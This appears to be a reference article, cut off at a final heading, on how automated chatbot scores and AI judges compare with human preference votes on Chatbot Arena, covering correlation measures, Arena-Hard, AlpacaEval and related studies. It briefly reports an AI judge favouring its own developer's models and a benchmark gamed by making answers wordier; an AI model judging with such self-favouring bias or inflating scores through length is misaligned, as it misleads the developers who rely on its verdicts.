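# Automated chatbot scores as predictors of human preference

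## What is compared when an automated score is checked against human preference?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue what a user has typed. Developers often compare these models, for instance to decide which version to release. They can ask people which answers they prefer, but this takes many people and a lot of time. An automated score is any number a chatbot receives without a human rating its answers, and it costs much less.

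Developers often defend an automated score by showing that it ranks models much as people do. To check this, they compare the automated scores of a set of models with human preference ratings for the same models. These ratings are estimates of each model's strength, based on many human choices between pairs of answers. A correlation coefficient then measures how closely the scores and ratings agree.

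### Automated scores

The most common automated scores come from fixed-answer tests, whose questions have known correct answers. MMLU, a widely used example, has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. A program compares the model's answers with the key and reports the percentage correct. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the popularity of these tests partly to their low cost and reproducible results.

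Many questions put to a chatbot have no single correct answer, and for these researchers first borrowed text-overlap formulas from neighbouring fields. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares a reply with a reference, an example of a good reply that a person has written. It takes the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, then the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to sequences of N words, usually four:

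BLEU-N = b × exp(β₁ log P₁ + β₂ log P₂ + … + βₙ log Pₙ)

Here each P is the share of matching sequences of one length, the β are weights (usually equal), and b is a penalty for replies that are too short. Since the formula in effect multiplies the shares, a single zero makes the whole score zero unless the programmer adds a small smoothing constant. METEOR also counts synonyms, shared word stems and paraphrases as matches. One version of ROUGE, a metric from automatic summarisation, uses the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

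An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. It can work without a reference answer, so it suits open-ended questions. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval rely on AI judges.

### Blind votes and ratings

The best-known human preference ratings come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any question, and the site shows two models' answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for one of them, declares a tie, or rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote so that their reputations don't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

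The platform chooses which two models a visitor compares, favouring pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the statistical uncertainty. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. In May 2025 LMArena, the organisation then running the site, counted over 3 million votes and more than 400 models.

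A vote records only who won. To get from votes to ratings, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every model one number, ξ, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two models' numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ of B − ξ of A))

A computer searches for the set of numbers under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. Adding the same amount to every number changes none of the predictions, so only the gaps between models carry information. Leaderboards usually convert the numbers to the scale familiar from chess. If a and b are the ratings of models A and B on that scale, then

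P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, so people should prefer the higher-rated model in 64% of comparisons. A lead of 400 points corresponds to 91%, and equal ratings to 50%.

Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement by the research group that founded the site, describes the change to Bradley–Terry. Many of the models on Arena are fixed versions, so there is little reason to give old votes less weight. *Arena-Rank*, the published code that LMArena uses to run its leaderboards, also fits a Bradley–Terry model.

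The gaps at the top of the current leaderboard are small. In the week to 22 November 2026, the top three models had 1527, 1520 and 1513 points, and the models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of each other, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site. A seven-point lead means people prefer the higher-scoring model about 51% of the time.

A single number per model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also hides differences between tasks, such as when a model wins on code but loses on poetry. Chiang and colleagues note that the ratings still have usable margins of error when the formula does not hold exactly. The ratings are still averages over whatever questions the visitors happened to ask.

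### Three correlation coefficients

Three coefficients are commonly used to compare the two lists. All run from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement), but they measure different things and give different figures for the same data. The five models below are invented. Each model's automated score is the percentage of its comparisons with the other four that an AI judge decides in its favor.

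| Model | Human rating | Automated score | Human rank | Automated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 | 64 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1250 | 68 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1200 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1150 | 42 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1100 | 26 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The average human rating is 1200 and the average automated score is 50. Model A is 100 points above the human average and 14 above the automated one, and the product of these deviations is 1,400. The products for B, C, D and E are 900, 0, 400 and 2,400, for a total of 5,100. Dividing this total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations (25,000 × 1,160) puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is 5,100/5,385, or 0.95.

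Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. Models A and B have changed places, so each has a rank difference of 1, and the other three have a difference of 0. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is a model's rank difference and n is the number of models. Here it gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Kendall correlation compares the order of models in pairs. Five models form ten pairs. The two lists order nine of these pairs the same way and one, A and B, the opposite way. The coefficient is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, or (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Thus, a correlation of 0.95 for one benchmark and 0.80 for another may reflect equally good agreement.

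The choice among the three correlations depends on whether the distances between scores matter. Widening the gap between two neighbours in the table, without changing the order, would change the Pearson correlation but not the two rank correlations. Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) chose Pearson in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting* because they wanted to know whether their automated score preserved the distance between the best and the worst chatbots.

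### Whole models and single answers

The correlations just calculated are system-level, since each data point is a whole model. Response-level agreement measures how often the answer with the better automated score is also the one a person chooses in individual comparisons, and it can be much lower.

Models A and C in the table are 100 rating points apart, so people choose A in 64 of 100 comparisons. Suppose the AI judge also picks A in 64, but its picks on individual questions are unrelated to people's. The judge and people will then both choose A on about 41 questions (0.64 × 0.64) and both choose C on about 13 (0.36 × 0.36). They put A ahead of C by the same margin but agree on only about 54 questions out of 100, compared with about 50 if both picked at random.

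This happens because a ranking depends on totals, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Over 1,000 comparisons, the random error in a win share of 64% is about 1.5 percentage points, even if individual verdicts are unreliable. Adding questions does not remove errors that always favor the same chatbot. The judge in the table ranks B above A, and if it does so because it scores long answers higher and B's answers are longer, the order will still be wrong after more questions.

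The same pattern appears in real data. Chiang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 judge a sample of Arena comparisons between a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the weaker Llama-2-13b. GPT-4 agreed with the visitor's vote 75.6% of the time. Overall win rates for GPT-4-Turbo were similar, at 78.8% according to GPT-4 and 81.2% according to visitors. The 75.6% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two voters who favoured GPT-4-Turbo at these rates without reading anything would agree on about 68% of the comparisons, ignoring ties.

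The contrast is sharper in the experiment by Svikhnushina and Pu, who asked an early OpenAI model to rate 2,200 conversations between people and 11 chatbots. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.274 across single conversations and 0.980 after they averaged the ratings for each chatbot. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of common mistakes in automated evaluation, cites a case in which the Spearman correlation was perfect at the system level, but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure. It recommends reporting agreement on single judgements alongside the system-level figure.

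Which level matters depends on the use. A company choosing between five models needs the order of the models and can tolerate a judge that is often wrong about single answers, because those errors can average out over many answers. A developer who wants the automated score to select the better of two drafts for a user needs it to be right about single answers, because each choice is a separate decision.

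### Criteria and constructs

Psychologists have terms for what such a correlation is evidence of, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. A criterion is something one can observe directly, such as the percentage of questions from a certain algebra textbook that a model answers correctly. A construct is an ability or quality that one can measure only indirectly, such as mathematical reasoning. When an automated score is checked against human preference, the criterion is usually the human preference rating, while helpfulness would be a construct.

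Predictive validity is evidence that a score forecasts a criterion. A fixed-answer test has predictive validity for Arena if models that do well on it go on to win votes there, whatever its questions are about.

Construct validity is evidence that a score reflects what it is said to measure. A test of helpfulness, for example, would have to cover what helpfulness consists of, and models should not be able to raise their scores through an unrelated quality.

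Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The claim that it can also do textbook linear algebra goes only slightly beyond this evidence, and one can check it by giving the model textbook questions. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert goes much further. Researchers disagree about how to define validity, but these meanings are enough to distinguish the two claims.

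### How human votes became the reference

The idea of predicting people's opinions from cheaper measurements is older than the present chatbots. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to evaluate telephone systems that, for example, looked up train times. The evaluator first asks users how satisfied they are, then records whether each conversation achieved its purpose and what it cost in time and trouble. A regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others, combines these into one formula:

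Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

The quantity κ is task success, corrected for the success expected by chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N puts κ and the costs on a common scale by subtracting the average of each and dividing by its standard deviation. Once the regression has supplied the weights α and w, the formula predicts satisfaction ratings, so evaluators no longer need to collect them. Automated scores are still meant to do this. Walker, Litman and colleagues also warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks without further tests.

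Their own worked example, in which two measurements account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction, uses invented data. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues had twelve people retrieve email by telephone in 36 conversations. The number of turns the user took and the accuracy of the speech recognition explained only 42% of the variation in these real users' satisfaction. The warning about transfer was also justified. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that formulas fitted to one telephone system predicted satisfaction with another to varying degrees, and that a formula fitted to novices had almost no predictive power for experts (0.04).

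Casual conversation was harder still, because it has no task whose success can be recorded. In *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) tried the method on about 32,000 conversations with Athena, a program that chatted with owners of Amazon's Alexa devices about films, music and similar topics. Their best model explained 13.6% of the variation in users' ratings. It could predict conversation length far better (86.5%), and they suggested length as a more reliable target for automatic training. But length and rating had a correlation of only 0.134 in the same data, so users did not necessarily rate longer conversations higher.

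In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether overlap formulas agreed with human ratings. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, and collected five replies to each. Some replies came from programs, one came from a human, and one was a random line from another conversation. Twenty-five volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the analysis used the ratings of 23 volunteers. On Twitter, the best overlap formula, BLEU with sequences of up to two words, had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the volunteers' ratings, and ROUGE had 0.12. On the Ubuntu forum, no formula had a correlation distinguishable from zero. The volunteers' ratings were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two randomly assigned groups of volunteers.

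One of their examples shows why. Someone suggests seeing a movie, and the reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something more active. If a program answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", the reply is sensible but its BLEU score is zero. Two good replies to a remark may have no words in common, unlike two translations of a sentence, which tend to share words. Formulas that compared word meanings using numerical vectors did little better. They did clearly separate newer models from older ones, so a researcher could easily have concluded that they measured quality.

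These correlations are across single replies, 100 for each source. They leave open whether an overlap formula could still rank whole systems correctly, which is easier, as the invented table shows. The result was still damaging for dialogue research, because nobody had good grounds for trusting the formulas in the first place. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, write that human judgement had become standard because automatic measures are biased, although they also call human ratings notoriously variable. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting*, still describe overlap formulas as weakly related to human judgement in open conversation, and human evaluation as the most reliable method available.

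Blind votes avoid some of the problems of asking people for their preferences. People use a five-point scale differently, but voters only have to choose between two answers. Visitors also ask new questions, which cannot already be in a model's training data, as a published test's questions can. To check whether anonymous visitors vote sensibly, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons and look up the facts. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% of the time in one set of comparisons and 90% in the other. Since even careful judges disagree fairly often, an automated score should not be expected to match every vote.

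Human judgements remained expensive to collect. Each of those expert judgements took three to five minutes. Visitors vote without pay in exchange for free use of the models, but precise ratings need many votes. In early 2024 the whole site gathered between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day, and the average model had about 8,000. The September 2026 edition of 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists one leading model at 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. Another had 72,099 votes, about 45,000 more, but its margin of 4 was only about one point smaller. Neighbouring models in the table are often only a point or two apart.

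Developers still pay for human verdicts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026. But a team training a model produces many intermediate versions and wants to compare them within hours, before any of them is fit to show to the public, so it cannot wait for thousands of votes on each. An AI judge can evaluate the same pairs of answers overnight, and researchers can test whether its verdicts are good enough to replace the votes.

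## How well do AI judges reproduce human votes?

An AI judge produces only individual verdicts. A benchmark's designers decide which questions the chatbots answer, which answers the judge compares, and how its verdicts become a ranking, and all three decisions affect how closely the ranking matches human votes. Arena-Hard, for example, takes its questions from Chatbot Arena, and its designers reported a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking.

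### From questions to a ranking

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe making Arena-Hard from 200,000 questions that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English, then used a clustering program to sort the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, checked every question for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. Greetings and questions about flirting by text message scored low. The team dropped questions with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with an average below five. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two questions from each. Most of the resulting 500 questions are technical problems.

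Each model under test answers all 500 questions. The judge compares each answer with that of one fixed model, the anchor, because comparing every pair of models would be expensive. Even 22 models form 231 pairs. Li and colleagues used GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, as the anchor and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

The judge sees the question and the two answers. It is instructed to work out its own solution first, then state its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. It judges every question twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. Each model thus receives 1,000 verdicts, which cost about 20 dollars in total.

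The simplest way to turn verdicts into a score is the win rate, which counts a tie as half a win. A model with 520 wins, 80 ties and 400 losses against the anchor has a win rate of (520 + 40)/1,000, or 56%. Arena-Hard counts heavy losses more than narrow ones and then, like Chatbot Arena, fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results. Chatbot Arena pairs each model with many opponents, but Arena-Hard pairs it only with the anchor and compares other models indirectly, through their results against the anchor. The fit therefore ranks models in the same order as their weighted win rates.

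### Agreement on single answers

The early case for AI judges rested on how often they agreed with humans on individual comparisons. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions and asked both GPT-4 and human experts to compare six models' answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

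An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by consistently picking the majority's answer, even if its judgement is no better than theirs. Suppose that on every question 90% of people prefer answer A. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because each of them is sometimes in the minority.

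Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the models, from about 70% when they were similar to almost 100% when one was far better. In a separate check with pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases after the two answers were swapped. Judging both orders, as Arena-Hard does, cancels a preference for the first answer, but if the verdict flips with the order, the question still provides little evidence about which model is better.

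### Correcting for answer length

Judging each pair of answers in both orders does not correct for a judge's preference for long answers. This preference made AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and baseline, easy to exploit. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by telling it to be wordy instead of brief.

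Their remedy estimates what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. For each model, they fit a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a win from several quantities. In simplified form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + d

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the anchor's. θ is the difference in strength between the two models, and d adjusts for the instruction, since some instructions suit one model better than the other. ΔL is the difference in length, which is divided by its standard deviation, s. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge rewards length. After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero, recalculates p for every instruction and averages the results.

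If a model has θ = −0.1 and φ = 0.6, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46. Ignoring d, the sum of θ and the length term is 0.36, which corresponds to a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, θ alone gives a 47.5% chance, so the model was favored because of its answer's length.

After this correction for length, the model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether it was told to be brief or wordy. AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ratings had not changed, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had favored longer answers more than the voters did.

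Li and colleagues added a similar correction to Arena-Hard, covering length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. To test it, they told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, which raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the same instruction lowered its score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

This kind of correction cannot separate padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they cover more of what the user asked, the correction removes part of that advantage along with the bias. Researchers can apply the same adjustment to human votes, where it is called style control. The 98.6% figure depends on style control.

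### What the 98.6% correlation measures

Li and colleagues focused on comparing models of similar quality, such as successive versions from one training run. They argue that a correlation coefficient is not enough for this because it ignores how certain each position in the ranking is, so they proposed further measures.

Separability is the share of model pairs that a benchmark can tell apart with confidence, meaning that the two models' score ranges do not overlap. To find these ranges, a program draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes all the scores. It does this 100 times, and each model's range contains 95% of its recomputed scores.

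Confidence agreement measures how consistently a benchmark separates and orders models as human votes in Chatbot Arena do. It is the average score over all pairs of models. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them.

Li and colleagues also use a Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. If a benchmark gives a model a 90% chance of being better than another, and it is better, the penalty is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. For a 60% forecast, the penalty is 0.16. If the model is actually worse, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36. Lower scores are better, and Arena-Hard scored 0.069, against 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.11 for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

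The other results below cover 20 models, with Chatbot Arena's English-language ranking of April 2024 as the reference.

| Benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.932 | 0.800 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.919 | 0.779 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.899 | 0.642 |

MT-Bench shows why the extra measures are useful. Its Spearman correlation is only slightly lower than Arena-Hard's, but it separates fewer than a quarter of the model pairs. A developer could use it to see roughly where a model ranks, but usually not to tell whether a new version is better than the last.

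The confidence agreement figures need some caution because Arena-Hard's published figure, 90.9%, is higher than the stated definition allows. Pairs that a benchmark can't separate count as 0 under that definition, so Arena-Hard could not score above its separability of 87.4%. Li and colleagues presumably averaged over fewer pairs than the definition implies.

The 98.6% figure, which is not in the table, is a Spearman correlation from a second comparison. Unlike the first, this comparison based the human ranking only on votes on difficult English questions, which resemble Arena-Hard's own, and applied style control to both the human votes and the judge's verdicts. The corresponding Kendall correlation was 0.937. Without style control on the judge's verdicts, the Spearman correlation with the same human ranking was 0.949.

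The 0.986 figure measures how well Arena-Hard predicts votes on hard questions after an adjustment for style. For predicting the ordinary English ranking, the relevant figure is 0.932. The Kendall correlation with that ranking was 0.800, which means that the benchmark and the voters ordered about 90% of model pairs the same way. AlpacaEval's figure also depends on the comparison. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98, but the same length-controlled benchmark reached 0.919 with these 20 models and 0.881 against the style-controlled ranking.

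The choice of judge made a larger difference. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with other judges, the Spearman correlation with the ordinary English ranking ranged from 0.705 for Llama-3-70B to 0.952 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3 Opus, among the strongest models of its time, reached only 0.770, so a capable model is not necessarily a good judge. GPT-4-Turbo also ranked OpenAI's own models slightly higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini's reduced this bias and raised the correlation to 0.965.

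The choice of questions mattered even more. The team ranked the models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, using 250 random questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The ranking's Spearman correlation with human preference was 0.455. It rose to 0.915 with 250 WildChat questions that had passed the team's selection procedure. Many everyday questions are so easy that most models answer them well, which leaves the judge to decide on small differences. In another check, the gap between a stronger and a weaker model widened as the questions met more of the seven criteria.

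### How the anchor changes the ranking

Newer results are less favorable. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult questions and 250 creative writing tasks. They collected answers from 22 models and had an AI judge compare every pair of answers to each prompt, which took 173,250 comparisons. From these they could work out the ranking with each of the 22 models as the anchor. They repeated the procedure with five judges.

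With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's September 2025 ranking. The correlation ranged from 0.32 with OpenAI's o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. A correlation of 0.48 means that the two rankings put about 74% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The Kendall correlation of 0.48 doesn't show that agreement has halved since 2024. Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations for the same data, so the better comparison is with Arena-Hard's earlier Kendall correlation of 0.937, or 0.800 against the ordinary ranking. Even these figures are not directly comparable with 0.48, because the judge, the models and the benchmark's questions were all different. The 2025 human ranking also covered whatever visitors had asked on Arena, not the 750 tasks that the judge saw, so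 a model that is unusually good at programming could rightly rank higher on one list than on the other. The spread in quality among the models also affects any correlation.

The study gives firmer evidence about anchors, because the questions and the judge stayed the same while the anchor changed. The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst anchor for every judge, whether Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the result with the human ranking or with the ranking from all pairs. On roughly 500 of the 750 questions, o3 beat every other model. When models B and C both lose to the anchor on a question, a win rate records the same result for both, even if B's answer is much better than C's, so the money spent on those comparisons doesn't help rank B against C.

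A very weak anchor has the opposite problem, since B and C both beat it. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models, was the anchor, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.827 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.957 for the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. In a repetition with AlpacaEval's questions and 11 models, the correlation was 0.600 with the old model Falcon 40B as the anchor and 0.964 with the best anchors. Human votes give weaker evidence of this problem, since the Llama 4 Maverick ranking correlated at 0.448 with the human ranking, close to the average for all anchors.

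Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a question informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. Verdicts have five levels, so a narrow loss and a clear loss count as different. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of the comparisons were informative, and with the best anchor, o3 Mini, 61% were. The share can't be much higher, because two models of similar quality will often do equally well against any third model.

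From these shares they calculated how many questions a benchmark needs. Suppose that model B does better than model C on 55% of the questions that distinguish them. A sign test, which only counts how often each of the two does better, asks whether such a lead could be luck. With a 5% risk of declaring a winner when neither is better, and an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, the usual formula gives

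n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The 0.05 in the denominator is B's lead over an even split. The result is 617 informative questions. If only 61% are informative, the benchmark needs 617/0.61, or about 1,012 questions. With o3 as the anchor it needs 1,372, while Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750.

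Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect. If B does better on 60% of the informative questions, 251 to 341 questions are enough, depending on the anchor. A test that also considers how clearly a model won or lost makes better use of the verdicts, but it still needed about 930 questions with a typical anchor when B does better on only 55%. With the present 750 questions, a developer can detect a substantial improvement between two versions of a model but will often miss a small one.

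More questions and better anchors would not bring the judge's ranking much closer to the human one. When DeepSeek-V3 compared all pairs of models directly, without an anchor, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking was only 0.495. The best of the 22 anchors reached 0.581, but with that many anchors, some will do well by luck. Most of the disagreement must come from the judge's preferences, the questions or the uncertainty of the human ratings. Among the five judges, the correlation for all pairs ranged from 0.333 for the small model Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B. This range of 0.18 is smaller than the range of 0.26 among anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, although developers usually choose the judge far more carefully than the anchor.

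It is better to compare all pairs if there are only two or three models, and otherwise to choose an anchor from the middle of the field. A trial with ten questions was enough to identify the least informative anchors. The anchor also needs to be replaced as models improve, because one that was average among the models of 2025 would lose to nearly all of today's leading ones and be as uninformative as Falcon 40B.

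### Similar models and other tasks

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) separately varied four parts of an automatic ranking system: the set of questions, the judge, the form of judgement (for example, grading one answer or comparing two) and the method that turns verdicts into a ranking. They used questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Agreement with the human ranking fell sharply when the models were similar in performance, which is when a developer most needs help choosing between them.

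The judge that agrees most often with humans on individual responses does not always produce the best ranking. A judge may be right about more individual responses than another judge but consistently favour one developer's models. Unlike random mistakes, this bias does not average out over many questions. The ranking therefore needs to be checked even when a judge does well on single comparisons.

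Outside chat benchmarks, agreement between AI judges and people varies widely. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets of human judgements about language, and tested how well 11 language models reproduced them. Some models were reliable on some tasks, but none was reliable on all of them. Agreement depended on the property being judged, whether the human judges were experts, and whether a person or a machine had written the text. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that researchers should check an AI judge against people on each task before relying on it. A judge that does well on general chat questions would still need to be checked on medical ones, for example.

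### A hard case: research proposals

Judging research proposals is one of the harder tasks that developers want to give AI judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Their research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and choosing a poor project can waste months of work.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience graded them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They first graded alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades.

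Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, so there was hardly any common preference to predict. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a revised judgement, colleagues from the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two grades differed by at least two points, and limited how often one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Anthropic, the company behind the study, explains that human judgement has to serve as the truth in such a task, so the team looked for cases where people agree.

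An experienced researcher's estimated accuracy on these 92 pairs is 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, which is only barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than guessing. With 92 independent pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, but these pairs are not fully independent because some proposals appear in up to ten of them.

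Some of the errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite being told not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Longer reasoning improved Fable 5 from 48% to 60% but did not consistently improve the other models tested.

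A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models had no discussion stage, and the commenter pointed out that Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. The benchmark therefore measures how well models predict fairly quick expert judgements, not whether they can identify research that will turn out to be useful.

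## Can a test that has little to do with conversation predict which chatbot people prefer?

Scores on multiple-choice tests often rank chatbots much as people do, even though the tests involve no conversation. An AI judge reads the same kind of answers that people vote on, whereas a program marks a multiple-choice question about nutrition, for example, without regard to tone or tact. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 automated scores with 55 human ratings and found strong correlations between most of them. However, the comparison covered only four chatbots, all from one family.

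### 160 scores for four chatbots

The chatbots were Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Apart from size, they differ very little. Most of the 160 scores come from fixed-answer tests of knowledge, common sense, reading, arithmetic or programming, and a few come from summarisation tests marked with ROUGE. Some tests produce several scores. MMLU produces one for each of its 57 subjects, and GSM8K produces four through different scoring rules.

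For the human ratings, the researchers wrote questions on common uses of a chatbot, such as finding a recipe or making a blunt sentence friendlier. People also held conversations of 3 to 15 turns with the models. Paid annotators compared each Llama 2 answer or conversation with one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, rating their preference from 1 (strongly for Llama 2) to 7 (strongly for GPT-3.5). At least three people judged each comparison. The 2,104 annotators judged 11,291 single questions and 2,081 longer conversations. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the questions and conversations into types such as career advice, poetry and proofreading, which gave every chatbot 55 ratings.

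Schaeffer and colleagues paired each automated score with each human rating, producing 8,800 correlations. Most were strongly positive, whether they used Pearson, Spearman or Kendall. But in three categories, annotators gave lower ratings to the models that did better on most automated tests. These categories were safety and two sets of questions designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be easier to mislead, or that the safety tests may be poor. Two other categories, language assistance and open question answering, had no clear relation to most automated tests.

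A test's subject was a poor guide to how well the test predicted preference. MMLU's questions on nutrition, human ageing and public relations had some of the highest average correlations with the human ratings, while OpenBookQA, a question-answering test, had one of the lowest. The team was surprised that open question answering was unrelated to most tests, even though several of them consist of questions. One strong predictor made intuitive sense because it tests whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its usual behavior, which users presumably want it to do.

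### What four models can show

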